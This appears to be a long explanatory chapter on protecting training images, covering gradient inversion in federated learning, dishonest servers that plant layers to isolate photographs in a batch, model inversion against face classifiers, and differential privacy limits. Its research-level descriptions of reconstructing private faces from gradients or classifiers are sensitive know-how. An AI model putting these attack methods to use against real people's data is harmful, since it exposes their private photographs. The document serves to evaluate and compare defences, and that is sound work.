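The data preparation gives an attacker another opening. Each hospital stay was cut into overlapping windows four hours apart to increase the number of MIMIC-III training examples, which rose almost 16-fold. The privacy test evaluates each window separately, but someone who holds a patient's whole chart could average the loss over all its windows, as Yu and colleagues did with shifted images.

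## Does training on augmented data stop images from being reconstructed?

An attacker who tests for membership already has the photograph. The company's branch offices worry instead that whoever runs the central server will reconstruct their badge photographs from the gradients they send. Suppose each office randomly flips, crops or blurs every photograph before computing a gradient from it, so that the server never receives a gradient computed from the original.

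### What the server gets back

The server still receives a gradient that comes from the altered copy, and in some networks it can recover that copy with the division that Geiping and colleagues described. A fully connected layer turns its inputs x into outputs y by

yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ

where A holds the weights and b the biases. Raising bᵢ slightly raises yᵢ by the same amount, and raising Aᵢⱼ slightly raises yᵢ by xⱼ times as much. By the chain rule, the gradients of the loss l are

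∂l/∂bᵢ = ∂l/∂yᵢ and ∂l/∂Aᵢⱼ = (∂l/∂yᵢ) · xⱼ

The office sends both gradients. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives xⱼ, unless the bias gradient is zero. If the layer is the network's first, x is the image.

If the bias gradient for the earlier row 10, 200, 10, 10 is −0.3, the four weight gradients are −3, −60, −3 and −3, and the server recovers the row exactly by dividing each by −0.3. If the office had mirrored the row first, the weight gradients would be −3, −3, −60 and −3, and the server would recover the mirrored row exactly. A photo of employee 217 still shows employee 217 after it is mirrored or cropped to remove an ear.

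Blur may protect images even less in training than in a published file. Published files round pixel values to whole numbers, which limits how well the blur can be reversed, but a training program that blurs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits.

In *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) broke a defence called PRECODE, which randomises the signal just before a network's last layer. The randomness multiplies the first layer's weight and bias gradients by the same factor, so they could cancel it by dividing one by the other, and they recovered the images perfectly.

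### Augmentations chosen to defeat the search

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, where this division does not return the picture, so the attacker instead uses Geiping and colleagues' search for a picture with a matching gradient. Gao et al. (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning with Automatic Transformation Search*, tried to make that search fail. They took sequences of roughly three to six operations from AutoAugment, a library of image distortions, and scored each on how well it resisted reconstruction and how accurate a network it produced. They reported that the best sequences defeated the existing attacks with a negligible effect on accuracy.

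Balunović and colleagues then ran Geiping and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 against two of the best-scoring sequences and a mixture of the two, using the gradient of one image at a time. For the first 10 to 20 steps of training, they recovered high-quality pictures despite the heavy distortion. The quality then declined, and by step 50 they could no longer reliably recover the input. So the defence works only once training is under way. At 32 photographs per step, the first 20 steps would use up to 640 of the company's 2,000 photographs. However, a gradient averaged over 32 photographs leaks less about each one than the single-image gradients in this test.

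Balunović and colleagues observe that gradients from a network with random weights are easy to invert, whatever the input. This is probably partly because an untrained network makes larger errors. An untrained classifier for 500 employees gives each name a probability of about 0.2%, so the gradient at the output for the right name is 0.002 − 1 = −0.998. Once the classifier gives the right name 99.9%, that gradient is −0.001, about a thousand times smaller, so the same amount of noise hides far more of it. When they added a fixed amount of Gaussian noise to the gradients of a small CIFAR-10 network, the best reconstructions had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of about 22 decibels (dB) before training and about 19 after 500 steps. At 20 dB, a typical pixel is off by a tenth of the full brightness range, and every further 20 dB makes the error ten times smaller.

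Gao et al.'s defence adds no noise to the gradients, so noise can't be the whole explanation. A trained network has presumably also learned to ignore details that don't affect the label, so many slightly different pictures give nearly the same gradient.

The company could avoid the early training steps that leak images by starting from a network already trained on public faces. But a dishonest server could send out new random weights in any round, so the offices would have to check the weights they receive, as Guo and colleagues recommend.

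### Servers that tamper with the model

A dishonest server can do much better than it would with random weights by inserting a fully connected layer directly after the input and choosing that layer's weights so that the division works on whole batches.

A batch usually gives some protection, because the office adds up the gradients of all its pictures. The division then returns a weighted mixture of every picture that activated the neuron. A neuron whose total is negative outputs zero and passes back no gradient, so if only one picture activates it, the mixture is that picture. One known attack picks weights that make this happen as often as possible. Another separates pictures by brightness. Suppose a batch holds two photographs with average brightness 90 and 120, and the server sets one neuron to respond above 100 and the next above 80. Only the brighter photograph contributes to the first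 neuron's gradients, while both contribute to the second's. If the server has given the two neurons equal influence on the rest of the network, subtracting the first neuron's gradients from the second's isolates the darker photograph.

Gao et al.'s defence can't stop the brightness attack because it replaces each photograph with one distorted copy. When Jeter, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *OASIS*, the recovered images showed what was in the originals.

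Jeter and colleagues' defence keeps the original image in the batch and adds altered copies. If the copies activate exactly the same neurons as the original, the server gets only an overlay of all of them. Rotating a picture by 90, 180 and 270 degrees leaves its average brightness unchanged, so the brightness attack can't separate the four versions. With eight photographs per batch and no defence, most of the images that this attack recovered from ImageNet scored between 130 and 145 dB, which is practically perfect. With the rotations, they scored 15 to 20 dB and were unrecognisable. The other attack was harder to stop. At the same batch size, it still recovered many images perfectly when the defence used rotations alone, and Jeter and colleagues had to add slanted copies to bring the scores below 25 dB.

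Flipping, the most common augmentation, protected images poorly because an overlay of a picture and its mirror image often leaves the subject visible. Badge photographs taken from the front would be especially vulnerable, since a face is nearly symmetrical.

Accuracy on ten ImageNet categories fell from 94.8% to 92.6% with rotations and to 90.9% with rotations and slanted copies. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by less than a point in both settings. Rotation also makes every batch four times larger, so training takes correspondingly more computation.

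Jeter and colleagues did not test a server that knows which copies the offices add. They argue that the server would not know the exact settings, and that even a mild blur is very hard to undo without the kernel. But quarter turns have no settings to hide, and Zhai and colleagues later estimated blur kernels from the blurred faces alone. An equal overlay of four rotations keeps one number for every four pixels, as pixelation in 2 by 2 blocks does. A server can't separate the four rotations with algebra, but with a face generator it could search for an upright face whose overlay matches.

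The proof also has a gap. It considers only two ways of isolating a picture, using either a neuron that responds to nothing else or the difference between two sums. Neurons less like those the attackers designed might differ in how they weight the four copies. The server would then have several different mixtures of the same pictures, which is what made it possible to separate the images blended by mixup.

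### Defences in combination

Huang, Gupta and colleagues compared several defences in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021). Four of the five researchers had designed *InstaHide*. They pointed out that Geiping and colleagues' attack relies on the private batch's labels and on the average and variance that the network's batch-normalisation layers computed for that batch. Offices need not share either. Without the average and variance, the attack on a single high-resolution ImageNet photograph produced nothing recognisable.

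They then gave the attacker both anyway, along with the identity and weight of every image in each blend, and tested the defences on CIFAR-10. Pruning sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero. The tested version of InstaHide blends private images only with one another, so it is weaker than the version with public images. The table shows results for 32 images per update and four images per blend. "Distance" is a neural network's estimate of how different the recovered image looks from the original, with 0 for identical images.

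| Defence | Accuracy | Average distance | Distance of the closest recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.37% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Mixup | 92.31% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Pruning 99.9% of the gradient | 83.58% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| InstaHide | 90.04% | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Mixup and 90% pruning | 91.37% | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| InstaHide and 90% pruning | 86.10% | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Mixup alone left the pictures highly recognisable. InstaHide with pruning made them almost unrecognisable, and Huang and colleagues concluded that offices can defend against the best attacks with a minor loss of accuracy. However, accuracy in the table falls by seven percentage points, which more than doubles the number of mistakes.

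They also estimated how long an attacker would need to recover one picture from InstaHide's gradients. The attacker has to reconstruct the encodings from the gradients and then apply the attack that broke the published encodings. For a client with 500,000 images, they estimate about 493 years on one graphics card. The company has far fewer images, and their formula gives about 290 hours for 2,000 photographs. Since the attack recovers the whole set at once, that is under nine minutes per photograph. The estimate assumes pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. It also assumes that the attacker can cleanly recover the encodings from batches of 128, which their own results make doubtful. A better attack would lower the estimate, which is based on one known attack.

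### Attackers who know about the defence

Later work undermined the part of the combination that changes the gradient. In *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the server takes public pictures similar to the private ones, computes the gradient each would produce, applies the same defence that the offices use, and trains a network to recover the picture directly from the result. The recognition attack on blurred faces works in the same way.

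On CIFAR-10, with one picture per update and a small classifier, the squared error of Wu and colleagues' attack was about a tenth of the best earlier attack's on noisy gradients and about two thirds of it on pruned gradients. Training the attack on 5,000 public pictures worked nearly as well as training it on 50,000, and 500 were enough to beat the earlier attacks. Wu and colleagues tested updates of only one or four pictures and did not try the method on augmented or InstaHide images. In principle it carries over, since a server operator who knows how participants distort their photographs can distort the public ones in the same way.

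Balunović and colleagues explain why it helps to know the defence. The best possible attacker, given a gradient g, looks for the picture x that maximises

log p(g | x) + log p(x)

to a close approximation. Here p(x) is the prior, and p(g | x) is the probability that an office with picture x would send g after applying its defence. An attack that ignores the defence uses the wrong p(g | x). When they set a random half of the gradient's entries to zero and added Gaussian noise, an attack that modelled both steps reached 20.7 dB on CIFAR-10 before training, and the best of three that did not model them reached 18.7.

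In *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) attacked compressed and noisy gradients from higher-resolution pictures. Their attack searches for a small version of the picture, which has fewer unknowns, and then enlarges it. They also report that some reconstructions reveal private information without matching the original pixel by pixel. The distance scores in the table above could therefore make a defence look better than it is.

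### Erasing part of every photograph

Augmentation has worked better against model inversion, where the attacker has only the finished classifier. Random erasing covers a randomly placed square of each training picture with a flat colour and moves the square on every pass. Tran and colleagues found that erasing 40% of each picture reduced the attack's success rate against a face classifier from 88.67% to 27.75%, while the classifier's accuracy rose from 94.22% to 96.05%.

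That gain depends on the baseline. In another of Tran and colleagues' experiments, with the same kind of network and the same photographs, the undefended classifier reached 97.69%. Against that baseline, the same erasing lowers accuracy by 1.64 points. Several unrelated augmentations also beat the 94.22% classifier, so it was probably weak. The second experiment still supports the defence, because it compares three ways of hiding the same share of the data.

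| Share hidden | Random square: accuracy / attack success | Same square on every pass: accuracy / attack success | Whole photographs left out: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.69% / 87.12% | 97.69% / 87.12% | 97.69% / 87.12% |
| 20% | 97.64% / 66.32% | 96.79% / 69.81% | 97.52% / 87.03% |
| 40% | 96.05% / 27.75% | 93.10% / 28.49% | 97.30% / 89.03% |
| 50% | 93.77% / 15.98% | 86.69% / 14.86% | 97.21% / 87.59% |

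Leaving out half of each person's photographs on every pass did nothing to stop the attack, although the classifier trained on as few pixels as it did with the square. Protection came from never showing the classifier a whole face at once. Moving the square made little difference to the attack but preserved the classifier's accuracy, because the classifier eventually saw every part of each photograph.

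Tran and colleagues explain the effect through the classifier's features, the numbers it computes for a picture just before choosing a name. The features of inverted pictures tend to match those of the training data. An undefended classifier is trained on whole faces, but random erasing removes a piece of each face, so the features of the inverted pictures overlap only partly with those of the real, intact photographs. The features of an intact photograph are still far from those of other people's photographs, so the classifier names it correctly. The evidence for this explanation is plots for a few people, but the explanation fits the table.

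Other augmentations helped less on the same task. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another, left the attack at 67.12%, and random cropping left it at 74.22%. Gaussian blur left it at 87.12%, barely below the 88.67% it reached with no defense. Blurring the badge photographs during training would therefore do almost nothing against the auditor's search.

### Where random erasing falls short

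Random erasing reduces accuracy more on small pictures. With celebrity faces of 64 by 64 pixels, it lowered the accuracy of three networks by six to seven points, and the strongest attack still succeeded against 67% to 77% of targets, down from 97% to 99%. On large pictures, a newer attack did better than the usual one. For one classifier, erasing between 10% and 40% of each picture reduced the usual attack's success rate to 48%, but the newer attack's only to 73%. Erasing up to 80% reduced the newer attack's success rate to 25%, and the classifier's accuracy was 93.33%.

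Tran and colleagues also showed people one reconstruction from their classifier and one from a rival defence's, and asked which resembled the real photograph. Of 1,590 votes, 509 were for theirs and 537 for the rival's. The paper's text gives 22 of the remaining votes to "both" and 522 to "neither", but its table reverses these two figures. People therefore saw a resemblance in the reconstructions from Tran and colleagues' classifier in a third of votes if the text is right, or nearly two thirds if the table is.

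Tran and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how much of each training picture the developers erased, and who erases the same share of each candidate face before the classifier scores it. The attack's success rate fell from 15.97% to 10.50% against one classifier and from 43.07% to 38.53% against another. They suggest that the erased square's constant movement kept the search from converging. If so, an attacker might do better by scoring many erased copies of a candidate at each step and averaging the corrections, as Mei and colleagues did when they steered an image generator. Tran and colleagues report only the simpler attack.

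Random erasing also combines well with negative label smoothing, which pushes the label values for wrong names below zero. Negative smoothing makes model inversion harder, while ordinary label smoothing can make it easier. With both defenses, the attack succeeded against 3.75% of targets, and the classifier was 93.69% accurate, compared with 95.43% for an undefended one.

The tests on large pictures used FaceScrub, which has about 200 photographs of each celebrity, while the company has four of each employee. A classifier trained on so few pictures per person, with part of each picture removed, might lose more accuracy than these tests suggest.

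### Altering photographs before handing them over

Random erasing depends on the developer, who has to apply it on every pass. *Data-Centric Defense* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) instead offers augmentations that people can apply to their own pictures before uploading them, without the developer's cooperation. The altered pictures change the classifier's loss landscape, which is the loss it assigns to every possible input. Model inversion searches for the target's face by reducing this loss, and the alterations are meant to make the face hard to find. On standard face-recognition tests, attacks succeeded against at most 5% of targets, and accuracy fell by 2%.

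Those results come from existing attacks. A misleading landscape may protect less well against an attacker who knows it is misleading and, for example, trains a second classifier on the first one's outputs and searches that one instead.

The person uploading the pictures also has to consider what the developer can see. If employee 217 alters her badge photographs so that nobody can invert the door classifier, the company still receives the altered photographs and may be able to recognise her in them.

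## What does differential privacy guarantee that blurring and augmentation do not?

However heavily someone blurs or augments their photographs, the protection depends on which attacks people try. Differential privacy (DP) limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks nobody has invented yet, through random noise that developers add during training.

### The definition

Suppose the company trains its drink-detecting camera twice, once with employee 217's selfie and once without it. Training involves random choices, so either run could produce many different models. A training program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and for any set S of possible results,

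P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a result that turns up 1% of the time without the selfie can turn up at most 2.7% of the time with it. The formula also holds with the two datasets swapped, so the selfie can't make any result much rarer either.

δ allows for a small chance of failure. A program that published one of the company's 2,000 photographs in full, chosen at random, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/2,000, even though it would expose someone every time. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, say that meaningful protection against membership inference needs ε of about 1 and δ no larger than one divided by the number of records. The program in the example meets that limit on δ, which suggests that δ should be well below it.

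A blur cannot satisfy the differential privacy inequality for any ε, because the same photograph always blurs to the same picture. That picture has probability 1 with one photograph and probability 0 with another that blurs differently, so the inequality would require 1 to be at most e^ε times 0. An attacker can therefore blur several candidate photographs and compare the results with the published picture.

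Random augmentation alone does not provide differential privacy (DP). Under DP, any result that is likely with employee 217's selfie in the training data must also be reasonably likely without it. Even if a program flips images at random, a mirror image of her selfie could only have come from her selfie. Developers therefore add noise that can take any value.

### Capping each photograph's influence

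The usual method is DP-SGD, which changes ordinary training in two places. In each step, the program picks each photograph with probability q and computes a separate gradient for each one it picked. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The program then adds up the gradients, adds Gaussian noise to every entry, and uses the result to update the weights:

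g = Σ clip(∇ℓ(θ, z)) + N(0, C²σ²I)

Here z runs over the photographs in the step, ℓ is the loss, θ the weights, and σ the size of the noise as a multiple of C. The cap limits how much one photograph can add, and the noise hides contributions of that size.

After T steps, ε is roughly q√(T ln(1/δ))/σ, though developers usually calculate it more tightly. For the company's 2,000 photographs, with about 100 per step, 1,000 steps and δ = 1/20,000, reaching ε = 1 takes σ of about 5. In a model with a million weights, the noise added at each step is then about 5,000 times as long as the longest gradient a single photograph can contribute, while the gradients of 100 photographs add up to at most 100 times the length of that gradient. The model can still learn because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and mostly cancels out, while the photographs' gradients point in similar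 directions from step to step. Accuracy usually falls a lot when ε is small.

Developers also have to remove or freeze batch-normalisation layers. These layers compute averages over the whole batch, so one photograph would affect the gradients of all the others and the cap would no longer limit its influence.

The differential privacy guarantee covers the noisy gradients as well as the finished model, so it also limits gradient inversion, provided the noise is added before the server receives the gradients.

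### Calculations on the result

Differential privacy's guarantee extends to the output of any program run on a differentially private model, such as an attacker's inversion search with a face generator. This is called the post-processing property. It holds because the program's output falls in a given set exactly when the model falls in a corresponding set of models, and the definition of differential privacy already covers every set of models. The same property protects pictures produced by a differentially private generator.

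Under differential privacy, an attacker may already know a great deal about employee 217, but the model can add only a limited amount to that knowledge. Blurring offers no such guarantee, and Zhai and colleagues restored heavily blurred faces so that they were recognisable again.

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) define an "informed adversary" who knows every training record except one, as well as the training algorithm and the finished weights. They concede that this is unrealistic, but a defence that holds against this attacker also holds against anyone who knows less.

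Privacy loss adds up across separate releases, but differential privacy limits the total. If the company publishes two differentially private models trained on the same selfies, each with ε = 1, their combined ε is at most 2. Blurring and pixelation have no equivalent rule, and a second pixelated copy on a different grid can reveal far more than the first.

### What epsilon allows a membership attack

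The manager who wants to know whether employee 217's selfie was in the training set computes something from the model and answers yes or no. Because that answer is post-processing, the definition applies to it directly. With δ = 0, the attack's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) must satisfy

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR and 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR)

The second inequality is the definition applied to the answer "no", with the two datasets swapped. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, ε = 1 limits the true positive rate to at most 0.27%. At ε = 8, the first inequality gives a limit above 100%, so the second sets the limit, at 99.97%. The table also shows the highest possible accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members, which is e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

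| ε | Most members an attack can flag, at 0.1% false alarms | Highest accuracy on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% |
| 6 | 40.3% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Rahmani and colleagues' attack flagged only 0.18% of members when the developers combined four kinds of augmentation, which is below the table's limit for ε = 1. But that figure is an average over 30,000 pictures for one attack, while the limit holds for every picture and every attack. Real attacks may succeed far less often than the limit allows.

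The conclusions the manager can draw also depend on what he already believed. In *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?*, Yu and colleagues express the limit in terms of odds, which DP allows to grow by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose 25 of the 500 employees are in the alcohol programme and each gave one selfie, so the manager starts with a 5% probability that employee 217 is one of them. The model can raise that probability to at most 12.5% with ε = 1, and to at most 99.4% with ε = 8.

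### Why a weak epsilon can still stop reconstruction

Rebuilding a photograph requires much more information than deciding whether it was in the training set. Balle and colleagues point out that an attacker who can reconstruct a photograph accurately can also infer membership, by checking which of two candidates the reconstruction resembles. Preventing membership inference therefore prevents accurate reconstruction, but a model that allows membership inference may still prevent reconstruction.

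"Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries" tests an attacker who knows every training picture except one. The attacker trains many classifiers on the known pictures plus a different extra picture each time, then uses them to train a network that takes a classifier's weights as input and outputs the extra picture. This network recovered close copies of the missing pictures from ordinary classifiers trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. It failed against classifiers trained with DP-SGD, even at values of ε much larger than those that stop membership inference.

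Balle and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any reconstruction attack. Let κ be the chance that an attacker who never sees the model makes a good enough guess. When δ = 0, the limit on the chance of a good reconstruction with the model comes down to

κ · e^ε

If the attacker knows that the missing photograph is one of the 500 in the staff directory, κ is 0.2%, and ε = 1 raises the limit only to 0.54%. At ε = 8, there is no limit. If a million photographs are equally likely, the limit at ε = 8 is still only 0.3%. For a picture with many unknown details, κ is so small that the limit stays low even when ε is large. Any prior knowledge that narrows down the possible faces, such as a staff list, raises κ. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) warns that an attack's success rate may mean little without this baseline.

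Under this formula, the limit disappears once e^ε reaches 1/κ, which happens at ε = 6.2 for 500 candidates and at about 23 for the roughly eight billion people alive. A developer who wants to hide only who a photograph shows, not its exact pixels, therefore can't rely on ε in the hundreds.

Someone has to choose what counts as a good enough guess. Balle and colleagues give the example of a reconstruction that gets a car's licence plate right and the background wrong. It would have a high average pixel error but still harm the owner.

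Hayes and colleagues tested a better-informed attacker, who sees every noisy gradient from training. They subtracted the gradients of the known pictures and searched for an image whose gradient would account for the remainder. This attack began to work well between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000 on handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. It assumed nothing about the image beyond the range of pixel values. The researchers later gave the attacker a shortlist of candidate images, which is more dangerous.

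For DP-SGD that uses the whole dataset in every step, the earlier limit by Balle and colleagues becomes

exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √(T/2σ²))²)

as long as the first root is larger than the second. With 100 steps and σ = 14.1, the second root is 0.5. An attacker with 500 equally likely candidates then succeeds at most 1.9% of the time, compared with 0.2% by guessing. Hayes and colleagues derived a tighter limit and built an attack that nearly reaches it, so there is little room left for improvement on either side. They also found that different settings of DP-SGD with the same ε can allow quite different rates of reconstruction. A developer who worries mainly about reconstruction should therefore calculate its limit directly, because ε alone is a poor guide.

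### One photograph or one person

These limits apply per record, which in image training usually means per photograph. If someone contributes k photographs, the guarantee for the whole set is kε. With ε = 1 per photograph, a person with 20 photographs gets only ε = 20, and the bound e²⁰ is about 485 million. Any nonzero δ grows too. Each employee's four badge photographs turn ε = 1 into ε = 4, which raises the maximum share of people an attacker can flag at 0.1% false alarms from 0.27% to 5.5%.

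The same problem affects the hospital records that Fracarolli and colleagues cut into overlapping windows. A guarantee that covers a single window is many times weaker for a patient whose stay produced dozens of windows.

This helps explain why researchers have reported that DP fails against model inversion. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that DP in its usual form did little to stop their attack. The classifier they attacked had learned to recognize each celebrity from many photographs. Balle and colleagues note that model inversion typically recovers what the training records of one label have in common, not any single record, and that this leaks private information when the label is a person. Limiting each photograph's influence doesn't hide what all of a person's photographs share.

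Developers can instead guarantee privacy per person by treating all of one person's photographs as a single record and capping their combined gradient. A door-camera classifier trained without employee 217's photographs would name her correctly about 0.2% of the time, by chance. If training guarantees ε = 1 per person, the finished classifier can name her correctly at most 0.54% of the time. Even with ε = 1 per photograph, or 4 per person, the limit is 10.9%. A door camera that reliably recognises the staff has to depend heavily on each person's photographs, so no training method can give it a small ε per person. The drink-detecting camera is a better fit for DP because it can learn what drunk people have in common without relying on any one person's photographs.

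DP covers only the output of the private calculation. It doesn't protect a selfie that employee 217 also posted on social media, or a badge photograph that the company prints in a newsletter. It also allows conclusions that don't depend on a person's own record. If the camera's model learns that flushed cheeks suggest drinking, it will use employee 340's cheeks to assess whether he has been drinking, even though he never gave the company a selfie.

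### Altered copies in private training

Data augmentation makes several pictures from each photograph, and its effect on ε depends on how the program combines their gradients. Suppose the program makes ten copies of employee 217's selfie and caps gradient length at 1. If it caps each copy's gradient separately and adds them up, her selfie can contribute up to 10, and the same noise gives an ε ten times larger. If it averages the ten gradients before capping, her selfie contributes at most 1, as it would without augmentation, so the extra copies increase computation but not ε.

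Yu and colleagues' proof uses the same arithmetic. When a program averages over k copies, each copy has only 1/k of the influence, so the guarantee for a single copy is ε/k, and the guarantees for all k copies add up to ε. Adding copies therefore tightens the limit on an attacker who tests one copy, but not on an attacker who tests the whole set. This agrees with their experiments.

Blurring each photograph before private training leaves ε unchanged, because a blurred photograph is still one record and its gradient can still reach the cap. With mixup, however, a photograph that enters five blends can have up to five times the influence if the program caps each blend's gradient separately.

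### When random cropping counts towards the proof

Augmentation can strengthen the guarantee in one case, when it sometimes leaves the private part of an image out entirely. Durmaz, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) proved this for DP-SGD in *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping*. They defined neighbouring datasets as ones that differ only inside one rectangle of one image, such as a licence plate in a street scene, rather than in one whole record.

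DP-SGD already gains privacy from picking photographs at random, because a photograph that the program doesn't pick has no influence on that step. If a step without random picking has a guarantee of ε′, picking each photograph with probability γ improves it to

ε = ln(1 + γ(e^ε′ − 1))

Random cropping works in the same way. If the crop misses the plate, the plate has no influence on the step. The two probabilities multiply, giving an effective rate of

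γ(picked) × γ(crop overlaps the plate)

One of their settings has images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, crops of 100 by 100 and a private patch of 10 by 10. The crop can start at 901 positions along each side, and 109 of these make it overlap a patch in the centre, so the chance of an overlap is (109/901)², or about 1.5%. If the program picks 100 of 3,000 images per step, the effective rate falls from 3.3% to 0.05%. For a step with ε′ = 1, the formula gives an ε of 0.0008 instead of 0.056.

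Durmaz and colleagues proved that the centre is the worst place for a patch because crops include it most often, and they assume this worst case for every patch. They also proved that nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions about the model.

The calculation gives a stronger privacy guarantee for the same training, so developers can add less noise. The researchers tested this on networks that outline objects in street scenes, using crops of 505 by 505 pixels, about a third of which contain a given central 10-pixel patch. At equal ε, the score for overlap with the true outlines rose by an average of more than 40% for one network on the Cityscapes dataset and more than 110% for another. On a second dataset, A2D2, the average gain was 18%. The largest gain was 330%, at ε of about 5, which was possible only because the score without the new calculation was below a quarter of the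 maximum.

Several conditions limit the result. Any overlap counts as full exposure, even if it is only a corner of the plate. Developers must choose the patch size in advance, and the stated ε is too low if the private area is larger than they assumed. A plate close to the camera would probably exceed 10 pixels. If developers use a face detector to choose the area, they must train it privately or on public data. The guarantee covers only the patch, so it does not hide whether the rest of the street scene was in the training set.

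The gain disappears for badge photographs because a centred face fills most of the picture, so every useful crop contains some of it. In small pictures, a crop can leave out too much. On handwritten digits, crops of 10 by 10 pixels cut accuracy from over 99% to below 26% even without added noise, because part of an 8 can look like a 3.

Durmaz and colleagues also tested whether adding Gaussian noise to the training images would strengthen the guarantee, as earlier work had shown for time-series forecasting. At noise levels a network can tolerate, the privacy gain was negligible, and accuracy fell below that of ordinary DP-SGD. The noise has to be large enough to hide any change to the private patch, and a colour patch of 10 by 10 pixels can change by a total distance of 255 × √300, or about 4,400. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1,000, about four times the whole range from black to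 white, gave worse privacy than cropping. Blurring can't strengthen the guarantee in this way either, because a blurred copy always depends on the private patch.

### Adding the noise to the picture

Developers who publish photographs instead of a model can add noise to the photographs. *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (2025) describes local differential privacy, in which users add noise to their own data and share only the noisy version because they don't trust the recipient. Under the strictest local definition with a small ε, any two photographs must produce nearly the same distribution of noisy versions, so the published picture would be almost useless.

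In 2018, Fan, in *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy*, proposed protecting smaller differences. Two images count as neighbours if they differ in at most m pixels. Her method, DP-Pix, divides the image into blocks of b by b pixels, averages each block, and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. The typical size of this noise, called its scale, is

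255m / (b²ε)

The formula follows from the worst case, in which m pixels each change from black to white and the block averages change by a total of 255m/b². Without averaging, the noise added to each pixel would need a scale of 255m/ε, which is b² times as large.

With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, ε = 1 and m = 16, the noise scale is about 16 grey levels, and the picture looks much like an ordinary pixelated one. But 16 pixels are a tiny part of a face. Protecting a whole face of 96 by 96 pixels requires m = 9,216, which raises the noise scale to 9,180 grey levels. That is 36 times the difference between black and white, so every block comes out almost at random.

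Setting m = 16 also gives a very weak guarantee for the whole face. A 96 by 96 face contains 576 groups of 16 pixels, so ε = 1 for one group becomes ε = 576 for the face.

Fan tested DP-Pix on the set of 40 people that McPherson and colleagues had used, and on handwritten digits. The attacker trained a network on labelled pictures with the same kind of noise. All rows with noise use blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and m = 16.

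| ε | Noise scale, in grey levels | Faces named correctly | Digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation without noise | 0 | 96.25% | 52.13% |
| 1 | 16 | 77.50% | 22.95% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 43.75% | 21.51% |
| 0.3 | 53 | 18.75% | 20.41% |
| 0.1 | 159 | 3.75% | 16.41% |
| Guessing | – | 2.50% | 10.00% |

At ε = 0.1, the network did little better than guessing on faces. The proof does not explain this, because ε for a whole 92 by 112 pixel face is still about 64 at this setting. As with any informal defence, the 3.75% is a measured result for one attack, and a stronger attack might do better.

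Reilly and Fan compared DP-Pix with three other methods in *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation*. With blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, their network identified 68% of DP-Pix faces at ε = 1 and 83% at ε = 5. At ε = 0.1 it identified 10%, compared with 58% for DP-SVD, which adds noise to a few numbers that summarise the picture's structure. DP-SVD uses a definition in which protection weakens as two pictures become more different, so its ε values are not directly comparable with those of DP-Pix.

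Reilly and Fan also found that post-processing can help an attacker without breaking a formal guarantee. A method called Snow turns a random share of the pixels grey. At its weakest setting, δ = 0.8, it leaves 80% of the pixels untouched. A standard iris recogniser matched 10% of these pictures to the right person. After a median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, it matched 77%, because the blur removed the grey specks. The formal guarantee did not change, but it had never been strong enough to rule out such an attack.

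*Differential Privacy for Image Publication* introduced another of Fan's methods, DP-Blur, as a private version of Gaussian blur. DP-Blur pixelates the image, adds noise and then blurs the result to make it look smoother. The privacy comes entirely from the pixelation and the noise. Because the blur comes after the noise, it is post-processing and does not weaken the guarantee.

In *IdentityDP*, Wen, Song and colleagues (2021) use a network to split a face into numbers that describe identity and numbers that describe everything else, such as expression and background. They add Laplace noise to the identity numbers and generate a new face from both sets. The results look natural, but the guarantee covers only the identity numbers. If the network leaves traces of identity in the other set, the guarantee doesn't limit how much of those traces reaches the new face. Wen and colleagues also assume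 that a face that fools one recogniser's measure of identity will fool the others.

### A scrambled image with no guarantee

Some augmentations make pictures so unrecognisable that they seem to provide DP on their own. Tschöpe, Fortes Rey and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Boosting Classification with Quantum-Inspired Augmentations*. Their method, which can run on an ordinary computer, treats pixel values as the state of a quantum computer and applies random rotations like those that noise causes in real quantum hardware. Small rotations improved an image classifier, and large ones turned pictures into visual noise.

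Tschöpe and colleagues proved that the rotations are not differentially private. They take two images that still differ after rotation. The program outputs the rotated version of the first image with probability 1 if it started from that image and probability 0 if it started from the second, so no finite ε satisfies the definition of differential privacy unless δ is 1.

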